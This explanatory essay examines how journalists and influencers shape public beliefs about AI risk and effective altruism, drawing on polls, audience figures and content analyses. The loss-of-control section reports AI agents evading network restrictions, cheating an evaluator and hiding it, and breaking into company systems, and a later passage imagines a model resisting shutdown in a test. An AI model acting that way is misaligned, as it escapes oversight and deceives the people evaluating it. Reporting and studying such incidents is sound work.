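# How media and influencer coverage shapes what millions of people believe about AI risk and effective altruism

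## What are AI risk and effective altruism, and how can coverage change beliefs?

AI risk means the possible harms of artificial intelligence, from job loss and fraud to a future in which people lose control of the systems they built. Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. The two subjects became linked because some effective altruists concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best uses of their money and careers. Few people have read a technical paper on AI or gone to an EA meeting, and most know both subjects through news stories, videos and podcasts. Their beliefs therefore depend partly on what journalists and influencers (people with large personal followings online) choose to tell them.

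### The harms that "AI risk" covers

Some of these harms are already happening. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, describes chatbots that invent facts and users who trust AI answers without checking them. It found no effect of AI on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

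Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common they are. In 2025, several companies also added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop them. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, they say, a system must have the capabilities to undermine human control and a tendency to use them that way, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The worst version is an existential risk, one that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Some experts find extinction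 plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 could not cause loss of control in this sense. The definition in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) sets a lower bar: humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel, 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed, was responding to an actual incident. Between May and July 2026, according to the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company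 that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The panel concluded that all three conditions had come together outside a laboratory. It also wrote that the immediate lesson was neglected basic cybersecurity, and it made no prediction of a severe loss of control. (Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel, so the two documents are less independent of each other than they look.)

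Someone who tells a pollster that AI worries them could have any of these harms in mind, so a rise in "concern about AI" may be only weak evidence that more people worry about extinction.

### Effective altruism and how it came to AI

The argument behind much of EA is older than the movement. Singer (1972) wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* while nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. He proposed that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. A person who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than a life. The principle takes no account of distance, so a refugee ten thousand miles away has the same claim as a neighbour's child. Nor does anyone's duty shrink when millions of others could also help. Giving to famine relief is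 therefore an obligation rather than an act of generosity. Singer considered the objection that this asks more than ordinary people will ever do, and answered that what people are willing to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect.

Singer's principle leaves open where the money should go. GiveWell's *Our Story* (2018) describes how eight friends in finance tried to answer that in their spare time and asked private foundations what they had learned, but were refused. In 2007 two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and founded GiveWell to research charities full time. In November 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. It had 64 members after a year. Giving What We Can's *We're a global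 community giving part of our income* now reports 11,207 members, still few enough that most people will never meet one.

*The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) recounts that seventeen people chose the name on 3 December 2011 while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill argues for defining effective altruism (EA) as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and then acting on the findings. Unlike Singer's principle, this definition includes no duty to give. MacAskill wanted people of many moral views to be able to join, and 80% of the EA leaders who answered a 2015 survey opposed including sacrifice in the definition. Members were more divided, with 56.5% of the 1,843 surveyed in 2017 calling EA a duty or obligation and 37.7% calling it an opportunity. MacAskill also wrote that many critics,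 and much of the public, understand EA quite differently from the people in it.

MacAskill (2017), in *Effective Altruism*, gives extreme poverty, the welfare of farmed animals and the risk of human extinction as examples of the movement's causes. Among people who took the 10% pledge, 48% of donations in 2025 went to global health and wellbeing, 14% to reducing global catastrophic risks (including AI), 12% to animals and 26% elsewhere. Most of the pledgers' money therefore went to causes other than AI, though these shares don't show how much of EA is about AI because they leave out foundations and people's choice of career.

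AI became a cause in effective altruism partly through a method for choosing causes. In 2011 GiveWell began advising Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, on how to give away a very large sum. They looked for problems that were important, neglected by others and tractable, and in 2013 they started to explore global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* describes how this project became the funder Open Philanthropy. By mid-2025 Open Philanthropy had directed more than $4 billion in grants across all its causes, and that November it took the name Coefficient Giving.

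The other part is an argument about numbers. MacAskill wrote in 2017 that extinction would mean the loss of hundreds of trillions of future lives. Suppose the figure is 100 trillion, and some project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. In expectation (the probability multiplied by the number of lives at stake), the project saves 100,000 lives, which few health charities could match. The view that gives future people this kind of weight is called "longtermism". The obvious objection is to the multiplication, because the result depends on a tiny probability that nobody can measure. MacAskill lists as an open question whether one should simply maximise expected value in such cases. But the case for working on AI doesn't have to depend on future people. Anyone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at several percent has reason enough to work on it for the sake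 of the eight billion people now alive, so the main disagreement is over that probability.

EA also took ideas about AI from the rationalists, according to an explainer by the news agency AFP that The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried in October 2026. The rationalists are an online community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone. Many people belong to both groups. EA also drew followers from the technology industry and finance, among them Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, who went to prison for fraud.

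### Four ways coverage can act

Agenda-setting is the effect of coverage on which issues people think about. In the classic study, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 presidential campaign, and found that their ranking matched that of the news they could see almost perfectly. The match alone can't show that the news shaped voters' priorities, since editors also cover what readers already care about. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote before the Chapel Hill study that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about", even where it fails to tell them what to think. If a local paper ran a story about AI voice scams every day for a month, its readers would think scams were bad, as they did before,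 but more of them would mention AI when a pollster asked about the problems facing the country.

Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress. Suppose a company reports that its model resisted a shutdown command in a safety test. One headline writer presents this as a machine fighting for survival, another as a safety test that worked, and a third as a company judging its own safety. All three headlines are accurate, but the first leaves readers frightened, the second reassures them, and the third leaves them in favour of regulation. Zhou and colleagues treat something close to framing as a second level of agenda-setting, at which coverage conveys an issue's attributes as well as its importance. Scholars disagree about where framing ends and second-level agenda-setting begins.

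Much of the media's influence reaches people second-hand. Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld developed this idea in *Personal Influence* (1955), based on interviews with women in Decatur, Illinois, about how they made up their minds on everything from groceries to public affairs. In their "two-step flow", some people follow the media closely and pass on what they learn, with their own interpretation, to others who trust them. For example, a software engineer might hear a three-hour podcast about losing control of AI and mention it at dinner. Her father would never have played the podcast, but he might take the subject seriously if she does, or dismiss it if she laughs at it. The podcast's audience figures would not include him.

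The last mechanism depends on a one-sided relationship that Donald Horton and Richard Wohl named para-social interaction in 1956, when television was new. A host chats to the camera as if to a friend, and viewers come to feel that they know someone who has no idea they exist. For example, a man might listen to the same comedian on his way to work for four years. When the comedian says that an interview with an AI researcher kept him awake, the listener hears a friend's worry, though he would have skipped the same interview in a newspaper. A host who mocks "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may well cause a catastrophe, can draw on the same trust.

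### Awareness, belief, salience and action

Claims that coverage "works" often slide between four different outcomes.

- Awareness is having heard of something. Surveys overstate it, because some people claim to recognise names that don't exist, and careful researchers include an invented name (a lure item) to see how many.
- Belief is what a person thinks is true, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.
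- Salience is how important the issue is to a person compared with other issues.
- Action is anything the person does about it: calling a legislator, giving money, changing a vote or a career.

Denise, a hypothetical 52-year-old bus driver, sees a clip about AI and human extinction in her feed in March. The idea is new to her and she finds it silly, so her awareness has changed but her belief hasn't. In May she hears a podcaster she likes interview a researcher, and she now thinks there is perhaps a one in ten chance of something terrible, which is a large change in belief. But her rent has just gone up, and when a pollster asks what matters most to her, she talks about rent. She does nothing about AI. In September AI is all over the news and she mentions it to another pollster, but she is thinking of driverless buses, and her estimate is still one in ten. In October she signs a petition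 against driverless buses, mainly because a colleague asked her to.

A campaigner could report each of these episodes as a success, but only the last led to an action, and that action was unrelated to extinction. Action can also come before belief, since people who have signed something sometimes adopt the beliefs that go with it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Content analysis is the systematic coding of many articles or videos by topic, tone, source or frame. It describes messages, and its first weakness is the sample. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) started with 921,057 links to articles from six countries. Keeping only sites on a curated list of news sources, to exclude aggregators and press-release services, left 178,172. Paywalls and missing pages meant that only 31,252 of those could be downloaded, so the results lean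 towards news that is free to read. The language model GPT-4o then picked out the articles that reported an effect of AI. Tested against 300 articles that the researchers had labelled by hand, it scored 0.82 out of 1, which is accurate enough to show broad patterns but not small differences.

Even a perfect sample of coverage would not measure its audience. Zhou and colleagues coded 21,773 items about AI and health from news sites, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. Unless researchers add viewing figures, a count like this gives a video that almost nobody watched the same weight as one that millions watched. Counting alarming headlines also cannot show whether anyone felt alarmed.

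Repeated polls can measure how the audience's opinions change if pollsters put the same question to a fresh random sample each time. Small movements are mostly noise, because with 1,000 respondents a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of about 4.4. Answers also depend on wording, so results from different questions are weak evidence of a trend. A more serious limit is that polls alone often can't show what caused a change. In September 2026, a UN panel, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, and Anthropic's chief executive all issued warnings within weeks of one another, and that autumn's polls cannot by themselves separate their effects. Asking people whether they saw a given story doesn't solve this, because those who seek out stories about AI were probably more interested to begin with.

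Randomised experiments solve that problem. Researchers randomly assign people to watch, say, a clip about loss of control over AI or a clip about gardening, then ask both groups the same questions. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in everything except the clip, so a difference in their answers is the clip's effect. But the setting is artificial. Participants are often paid to watch something they would have scrolled past, no rival host tells them it's nonsense, and they usually answer within minutes. Most experiments are therefore better evidence of what a message can do to an attentive viewer than of what it does in a crowded feed. Researchers can run the test in the field instead, for example by showing advertisements in randomly chosen towns, but many people in those towns never see the message, so the average effect is smaller and harder to detect.

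How much the artificiality matters depends on the mechanism. A single clip is a fair test of framing, which can work in one sitting, but a poor test of agenda-setting, which builds up over weeks of repetition. The two-step flow can also spoil the comparison. If participants talk to each other, the gardening group hears about loss of control too, and the measured effect comes out too small. Para-social trust is the hardest to test, because a researcher can randomly assign ten minutes of a podcast but not four years of it. The best available substitute is to compare a host's regular listeners with strangers who hear the same words, but this brings back the problem that the regular listeners chose the host.

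## How many people do journalists and influencers reach on AI?

About one in five American adults regularly gets news from influencers, and about half say they have heard a lot about AI. Neither figure measures how many people influencers have reached with anything about AI, or about AI risk in particular. Audience figures for particular films, books and videos come closer to measuring that, but they are less reliable.

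### Where people get their news

In August 2025, 21% of US adults, or roughly 55 million of about 265 million, said they regularly got news from news influencers, according to the *News Influencers Fact Sheet* (2025) from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The share was the same a year earlier. Pew defines news influencers as people with a large social media following who often post about news, politics or social issues. The share was 38% among adults under 30, 23% among those aged 30 to 49, 16% among those aged 50 to 64 and 8% among older people.

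Of the people who regularly get news from influencers, 69% said they mostly happen to come across it, as did 77% of those under 30. That probably matters more for AI risk than for most subjects, because few people would look it up. Someone who follows a creator for jokes about politics can end up watching five minutes on AI and human extinction.

Traditional outlets still have larger audiences overall. In August 2026, 63% of US adults got news from television at least sometimes, 59% from social media, about a third from podcasts and 15% from AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Where Americans are getting their news in the digital age* (2026). But the share who prefer television fell from 34% to 28% in a year, while the share who prefer social media rose from 14% to 19%. The change has been fastest among young people. *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026)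 reported that 39% of adults under 30 regularly get news on TikTok, up from 9% in 2020.

Other countries are moving the same way. In online surveys across 48 markets for the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), an average of 54% of respondents used social media and video networks for news, compared with 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' own sites and apps. This was the first time that social and video networks had led. News podcasts reached 11% of respondents, 27% got news from creators who focus on it, and 46% got news from creators of any kind, including comedians and gamers.

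Creators and journalists share much of their audience, so adding the two together would count many people twice. The Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) found that only 3% of respondents relied on creators alone, and that people who follow creators use more traditional media than the average respondent. In the United States, 15% said creators met most or all of their news needs. The American figures are more reliable than those from India and the African countries, where the samples lean towards young, urban English-speakers. Creators mostly comment on the news or explain it, and few break stories. A newspaper investigation of an AI company may therefore reach most of its eventual audience through people who talk about it on YouTube, much as in Katz and Lazarsfeld's two-step flow.

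### How many people have heard about AI

In February 2026, 48% of US adults said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Another 48% had heard a little, so almost everyone had heard at least something.

How much people have heard about AI varies widely by country. Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026) covers 37 countries, where the share who had heard a lot ranged from 4% in Bangladesh to more than half in Japan and Germany. Income explains much of the gap. In Pew's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), the median share who had heard a lot was 50% in high-income countries and 27% in middle-income ones, where 28% had heard nothing.

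These answers are weak evidence of how many people have come across an argument that humans could lose control of AI. When Pew Research Center asked Americans what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and 4% gave a negative view of AI. People can hear a lot about AI from an employer, advertisements or a relative who uses ChatGPT, rather than from journalists or influencers.

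### What a view counts

Platforms publish counts of views, and each platform defines a view in its own way.

X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether or not they read it. The author's own visits count, and a person who sees the post on both a laptop and a phone counts twice. X counts video views separately, after two seconds of play with at least half of the player visible. TikTok counts a view as soon as a video starts to play, and counts replays too. YouTube has done the same for Shorts, its brief vertical clips, since March 2025. YouTube has never published its exact rule for ordinary videos, but creators usually assume that a viewer must choose the video and watch for about 30 seconds.

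For television, Nielsen, the company that measures American audiences, estimates how many people were watching in the average minute of a programme. If two million people each watch half of an hour-long programme, Nielsen reports an audience of one million. Its standard figure is smaller than the number of people who saw some of the programme, whereas an online view count is nearly always larger than the number of people who saw the video.

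If a clip of an AI researcher gets 3 million views on TikTok, fewer than 3 million people saw it, because TikTok counts each replay as a view. The total also includes people who scrolled past after one second. If the creator also posts the clip on X and YouTube, adding up the three counts will count some people more than once. There is no standard rate for converting views into people. YouTube gives channel owners an estimate of their unique viewers, but few owners publish it.

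### The audiences of particular works

80,000 Hours (2025), a career-advice nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, published unusually detailed figures for the first two films on its YouTube channel, AI in Context. The first film, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, retells *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which companies automate AI research and may lose control of the resulting AI. The second is about the July 2025 episode in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". 80,000 Hours later reported that by March 2026 the first film had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, estimated that the scenario's web page had "something like a million" visitors in its first few weeks.

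In the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks leading figures in AI what world his child will inherit. The film made $1,271,825 at the US box office, half of it in the opening weekend (The Numbers, *The AI Doc*). At about $11.50 a ticket, that is about 110,000 people. *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’* (Moore, 2026) reported that Netflix would add the film in the United States on 15 September 2026.

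| Unsponsored work on AI risk | Date | Audience | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, web page | April 2025 | About 1 million in the first weeks | Visitors, by a podcast host's estimate (80,000 Hours) |
| *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, YouTube | July 2025 | 8.9 million by December 2025 | Views (80,000 Hours) |
| Newsletter promoting that film | July 2025 | 500,000 | People on the mailing list (80,000 Hours) |
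| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | September 2025 | *New York Times* bestseller | A rank, without sales |
| Film on "MechaHitler", YouTube | Autumn 2025 | 2.7 million by December 2025 | Views (80,000 Hours) |
| *The AI Doc*, US cinemas | 2026 | About 110,000 | Tickets, estimated from takings (The Numbers) |
| *The AI Doc*, Netflix US | From September 2026 | Unknown | Release date only (Moore) |

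Podcast interviews and television segments are even harder to compare. YouTube shows how many views an interview has, but most audio apps don't show plays, so only the podcast's own team can estimate the total. Published television ratings usually cover a whole programme, so they don't show how many people watched a ten-minute item on AI.

People watched the first film in the table for 1.4 million hours in all, or about nine and a half minutes per view, which is 29% of its length. By Nielsen's method for measuring television, its audience was about 2.6 million (8.9 million views multiplied by 0.29), spread over five months. Even if each of its first 10 million views had come from a different American adult, the film would have reached fewer than 4% of American adults, and YouTube's viewers live all over the world. 80,000 Hours wrote that it lacked good data on who was watching or whether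 the films changed anyone's behaviour. People who bought a ticket for *The AI Doc* probably watched all of it, but they presumably already cared about AI.

### What the feed contains

A hit film is a small part of what people see about AI. In June 2026 Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, published a much broader study, *Memes > Doom*, in his newsletter Free Systems. His team searched for keywords related to positive or negative feelings about AI and collected about 25,000 videos posted on YouTube and TikTok in 2026, with more than 2 billion views in total. The videos were transcribed by machine. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, then judged whether each video was relevant and which side it took, repeated that judgment more strictly, and assigned each video a topic from a fixed list. The researchers set the models' thresholds by checking samples by hand, and they weighted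 each topic by views.

Videos that embraced AI led videos that opposed it by about 3 to 1, but the scan didn't measure how many people either group reached. Hall calls the two camps "adopters" and "resisters" because many of the adopters' videos express no opinion of AI. AI-made memes and effects made up 43% of the adopters' content, career and productivity advice 25%, and creative tools 15%. Scientific breakthroughs, the benefit AI companies like to stress, made up 1%.

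The largest topic among the resisters was the theft of artists' work (22%), followed by deepfakes and misinformation (19%) and job losses (13%). Existential risk made up 8%, and the most popular videos on it often showed well-known figures such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton giving their views. If the 3 to 1 ratio is also weighted by views, existential risk accounts for about 2% of views in the sample, or some 40 million.

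The reliability of the ratio depends on the sampling. Hall's method searches for positive and negative keywords, so a longer list or more common words on one side would change the balance. His post does not list the keywords. The method he describes also does not limit the views to Americans, although he treats the results as a picture of American experience. One of his readers pointed out a further problem with the memes: a clip of AI-generated dancing pandas shows that its creator uses AI, but not what the creator thinks of it. Without the memes, the ratio falls to about 1.7 to 1. The finding about topics seems more reliable, because a modest change of keywords probably would not close the gap between 22% for stolen art and 8% for existential risk.

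### Why the polls are gloomier than the feed

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Among adults under 30, 55% were more concerned than excited, the first majority in that age group, and their concern was still rising. They are also by far the most likely to get news on TikTok, so we would expect them to be the least worried if cheerful posts about AI made people less worried.

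Part of the answer is that someone can use AI and fear it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) covered another Pew survey, in which 49% of adults used chatbots and 40% thought AI would harm society. A graduate might have ChatGPT write her job applications because she assumes that every other applicant does. If she posts a video about it, Hall's models will probably classify her as an adopter, but she may well also be one of the 71% of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

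Much of the worry also predates the videos. Among people aged 30 and over, concern rose mainly between 2021 and 2023. The share of all adults who had heard a lot about AI then rose from 33% to 48%, but concern in the older groups didn't rise comparably, so more exposure doesn't seem to have made them much more worried. Many of them also rely less on social media for news. Pew Research Center's *Growing Share of Americans Say Social Media Is an Important News Source* (2026) found that 76% of adults under 30, but 41% of those aged 65 and over, consider social media an important way to keep up with the news.

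The enthusiastic videos in people's feeds may even add to the pessimism about AI that they seem to contradict. Another of Hall's readers objected that he had classified the creators' attitudes and ignored the audience's. A video with 2 million views counts as enthusiastic in his data even if its comments are full of complaints about "AI slop." Some of those commenters would presumably tell a pollster that they were more concerned than excited about AI.

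## What does news coverage say about AI risk, and who shapes it?

In the 2010s newspapers covered AI mostly as a business story, and mostly favourably. Coverage multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers disagree about how much more negative it has become. The harms journalists write about most are lost jobs, deception, privacy breaches and bias. Existential risk comes up in about 7% of the articles that report a harm, or roughly 3% of all articles on AI.

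### Coverage before ChatGPT

Ching-Hua Chuan, Wan-Hsiu Sunny Tsai and Su Yeon Cho published an early content analysis of AI in American newspapers in 2019. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) count it among several studies that found mostly positive coverage, focused mainly on business and progress. Chuan's team found little about ethics, and saw the negative share of coverage rise as the total grew. Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors later reviewed 30 published studies. Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that most of them found fast-growing coverage with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

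News coverage of AI can be positive without being hype. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles that mentioned AI in the title or first paragraph, published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded them. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor talk of dashed hopes, and talk of dashed hopes was more common than grand promises. The promises usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone with a stake in the product. The most frequent criticism, in 53% of articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

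Overall, more articles stressed benefits than costs, but only because of the Journal, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles and stressed benefits in 58% of them. In the other two papers combined, 46% of articles stressed costs and 34% stressed benefits.

The finding that coverage is positive also depends on whether people or software code the articles. Zai and colleagues collected 2,594 articles from a quality paper and a tabloid in each of four countries (the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland), ending thirteen days before ChatGPT came out. Eleven trained coders found an interpretation of AI in 1,588 of them. The most common was progress (35.5% of all interpretations) and the rarest was ethics. A topic-modelling program run on the same articles also put progress first and ethics last, but it classed most of the progress passages as critical, while the human coders had classed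 most as favourable. The researchers attribute this difference to the program's poor grasp of context. Newer language models read context much better, but the large studies of coverage since ChatGPT depend on them, and their counts of topics deserve more trust than any count of tone.

### How much of the news concerns existential risk

The broadest figure comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which started with 1.2 million links to English-language articles about AI from GDELT, a database of online news. The articles were published between January 2022 and October 2024. Removing corporate blogs, outlets without a political rating and pages that the software couldn't open left 42,853 articles from 27 countries. GPT-4o identified 16,312 that reported at least one harm, then categorized the harms.

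| Type of harm | Share of the articles that report harms |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several harms. "Existential" here covers extinction, AI that works against human interests, and loss of control that leads to war. About 1,180 of the 42,853 articles on AI, or 2.8%, fall into this category. Hall's scan of YouTube and TikTok suggested a similar figure, about 2% of views, although his sample and method were quite different.

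The 7.2% is a rough number. The researchers kept only the six categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases that human coders had found, and dropped others, including the concentration of power. In some of the six, the human coders disagreed with more than a third of the model's assignments. The researchers checked these disagreements and judged most of the model's choices plausible, but it plainly misclassified about 15% of the harms in the test sample. The news sample also has no articles in other languages, none from Latin America and few from behind paywalls. A single average for 34 months can't show whether existential risk took up a far larger share of the news in, say, mid-2023.

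### Differences between countries and between left and right

The ranking of harms was similar across regions. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of harm articles in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7% in North America, and its share was lowest in Africa.

Political leaning made a difference of about the same size. Using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 9.1% of harm articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% from left-wing ones. Outlets at both political extremes reported more harms than those in the centre. The most striking number, 23.1% for right-wing outlets in Oceania, probably means very little. The researchers describe these outlets as marginal in their sample, and the percentages reported for them would fit a total of 13 articles, three of them on existential risk.

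The same three researchers looked more closely at American politics in their six-country study, which uses the same database and covers the same months, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Allaham and colleagues sorted harms with a taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that has no separate category for existential risk and puts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with ordinary malfunctions. A fifth of American harm articles fell into that category. In left-wing outlets, these articles were mainly about products that worked badly, such as chatbots with guardrails that users could easily break. Right-wing outlets wrote more about AI that might "annihilat[e] humankind". The researchers support this contrast with examples rather than counts, and only about 460 of their 7,893 American articles came from right-wing outlets.

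Left-wing and right-wing outlets also focused on different victims when they covered discrimination and toxic content, which appeared in 36.1% of right-wing harm articles and 24.9% of left-wing ones. The right-wing articles complained that chatbots favoured leftists and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that rejected applicants of colour, and on the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition tool wrongly flagged her as a carjacking suspect. So readers on both sides could worry about AI bias but disagree about whom it hurts.

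Coverage differed most between countries on economic and environmental harms, which appeared in 44.6% of South African articles about AI harms and 25.1% of Israeli ones. Misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, got the most attention in Australia (38.6%) and the least in the United States (31.1%).

### Does the press repeat hype, or sell apocalypse?

Critics of AI journalism make two complaints that can't both describe most of the coverage.

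Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, argued that reporters follow the industry's lead and often take its claims at face value. His best evidence is a British study from 2018, in which nearly 60% of articles started from a company's product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada likewise found that outlets there covered AI more as business news than as science and included very few critical voices.

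Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote *The Techlash*, a book about coverage of big technology companies, makes the opposite complaint in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. She points to TIME's June 2023 cover, "The End of Humanity", and to an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% concerned positive uses of AI. Frightening stories about AI also draw readers. A Guardian writer reported that his article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as the companion article on best cases, and an essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared.

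For the years before ChatGPT, the evidence mostly supports Nielsen on who set the agenda, but it gives little support to the idea that elite newspapers passed on wild promises. The 2.8% of articles about existential risk don't amount to a flood, but Weiss-Blatt's complaint is about what people read, which article counts don't measure. If every article on existential risk drew five times as many readers as any other article on AI, a generous assumption based on one pair of Guardian stories, the topic would still account for only about 13% of the reading. The counts also ignore how prominent a story was, and they miss most paywalled papers, where some of her examples ran. She may well be right about a few months in 2023. None of these samples runs past October 2024, so we can't use them to settle either complaint for 2025 or 2026.

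João Magalhães and Rik Smit describe news coverage of AI as a "mediated technological drama", and think "hype" is the wrong word for it. In this drama, governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI in public, and journalists take part as well as report. Magalhães and Smit analysed coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. All three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to climate change. They also presented AI's arrival as certain and only its course as undecided. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, Magalhães thinks this has served the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist AI outright.

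His argument would explain why the two complaints can coexist. A sales pitch and a warning of extinction both convey that AI will be enormously powerful, and both can come from the same company. The Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit that funds journalism, goes further in its announcement *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), accusing Big Tech itself of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". The announcement offers no evidence for this accusation about motive. Many people who warn of extinction have never worked for an AI company, and some have left one in order to give that warning.

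### Whom reporters quote, and who pays

In the articles that Zai and colleagues coded by hand, journalists supplied 62.6% of the interpretations of AI. Most of the rest came from business people (13.4%) and scientists (11.5%), followed by other experts (6.3%) and politicians (3.2%). Interest groups and ordinary citizens barely featured. The program put politicians first, with 32.8%, because it counted people whom an article only mentioned as doing something. Politicians mostly described AI as progress or an economic benefit. The small group of citizens, campaigners and other non-scientific experts was the most critical.

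Vicsek and colleagues measured how an article's tone varies with the people it quotes. Each of the 208 articles they studied falls into one of the first three rows below, and the other rows overlap with those three.

| Whom the article quotes | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
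| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |
| Politicians and officials | 35 | 14% | 63% |
| Former company employees | 32 | 31% | 56% |
| Activists | 8 | 13% | 88% |

The pattern is strong, but it doesn't show that quoting a company makes an article more positive. The subject may determine both the source and the tone, since reporters call the company about a product launch and a lawyer about a wrongful arrest. Reporters can also disagree with everyone they quote. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in the New York Times still stressed costs, against 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

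Companies can also offer access. In a staff memo that TIME (2026) published on 31 August, its editors praised a cover story on OpenAI that drew on "unprecedented access inside the company" and recalled a March cover story on Anthropic that reporters had researched inside that company. The memo also announced a forum for AI leaders in Washington, following events in Davos, Cannes, New York and San Francisco. A magazine that needs executives for interviews and events has some reason not to offend them, although TIME's next big AI story, two weeks later, was unflattering to the industry.

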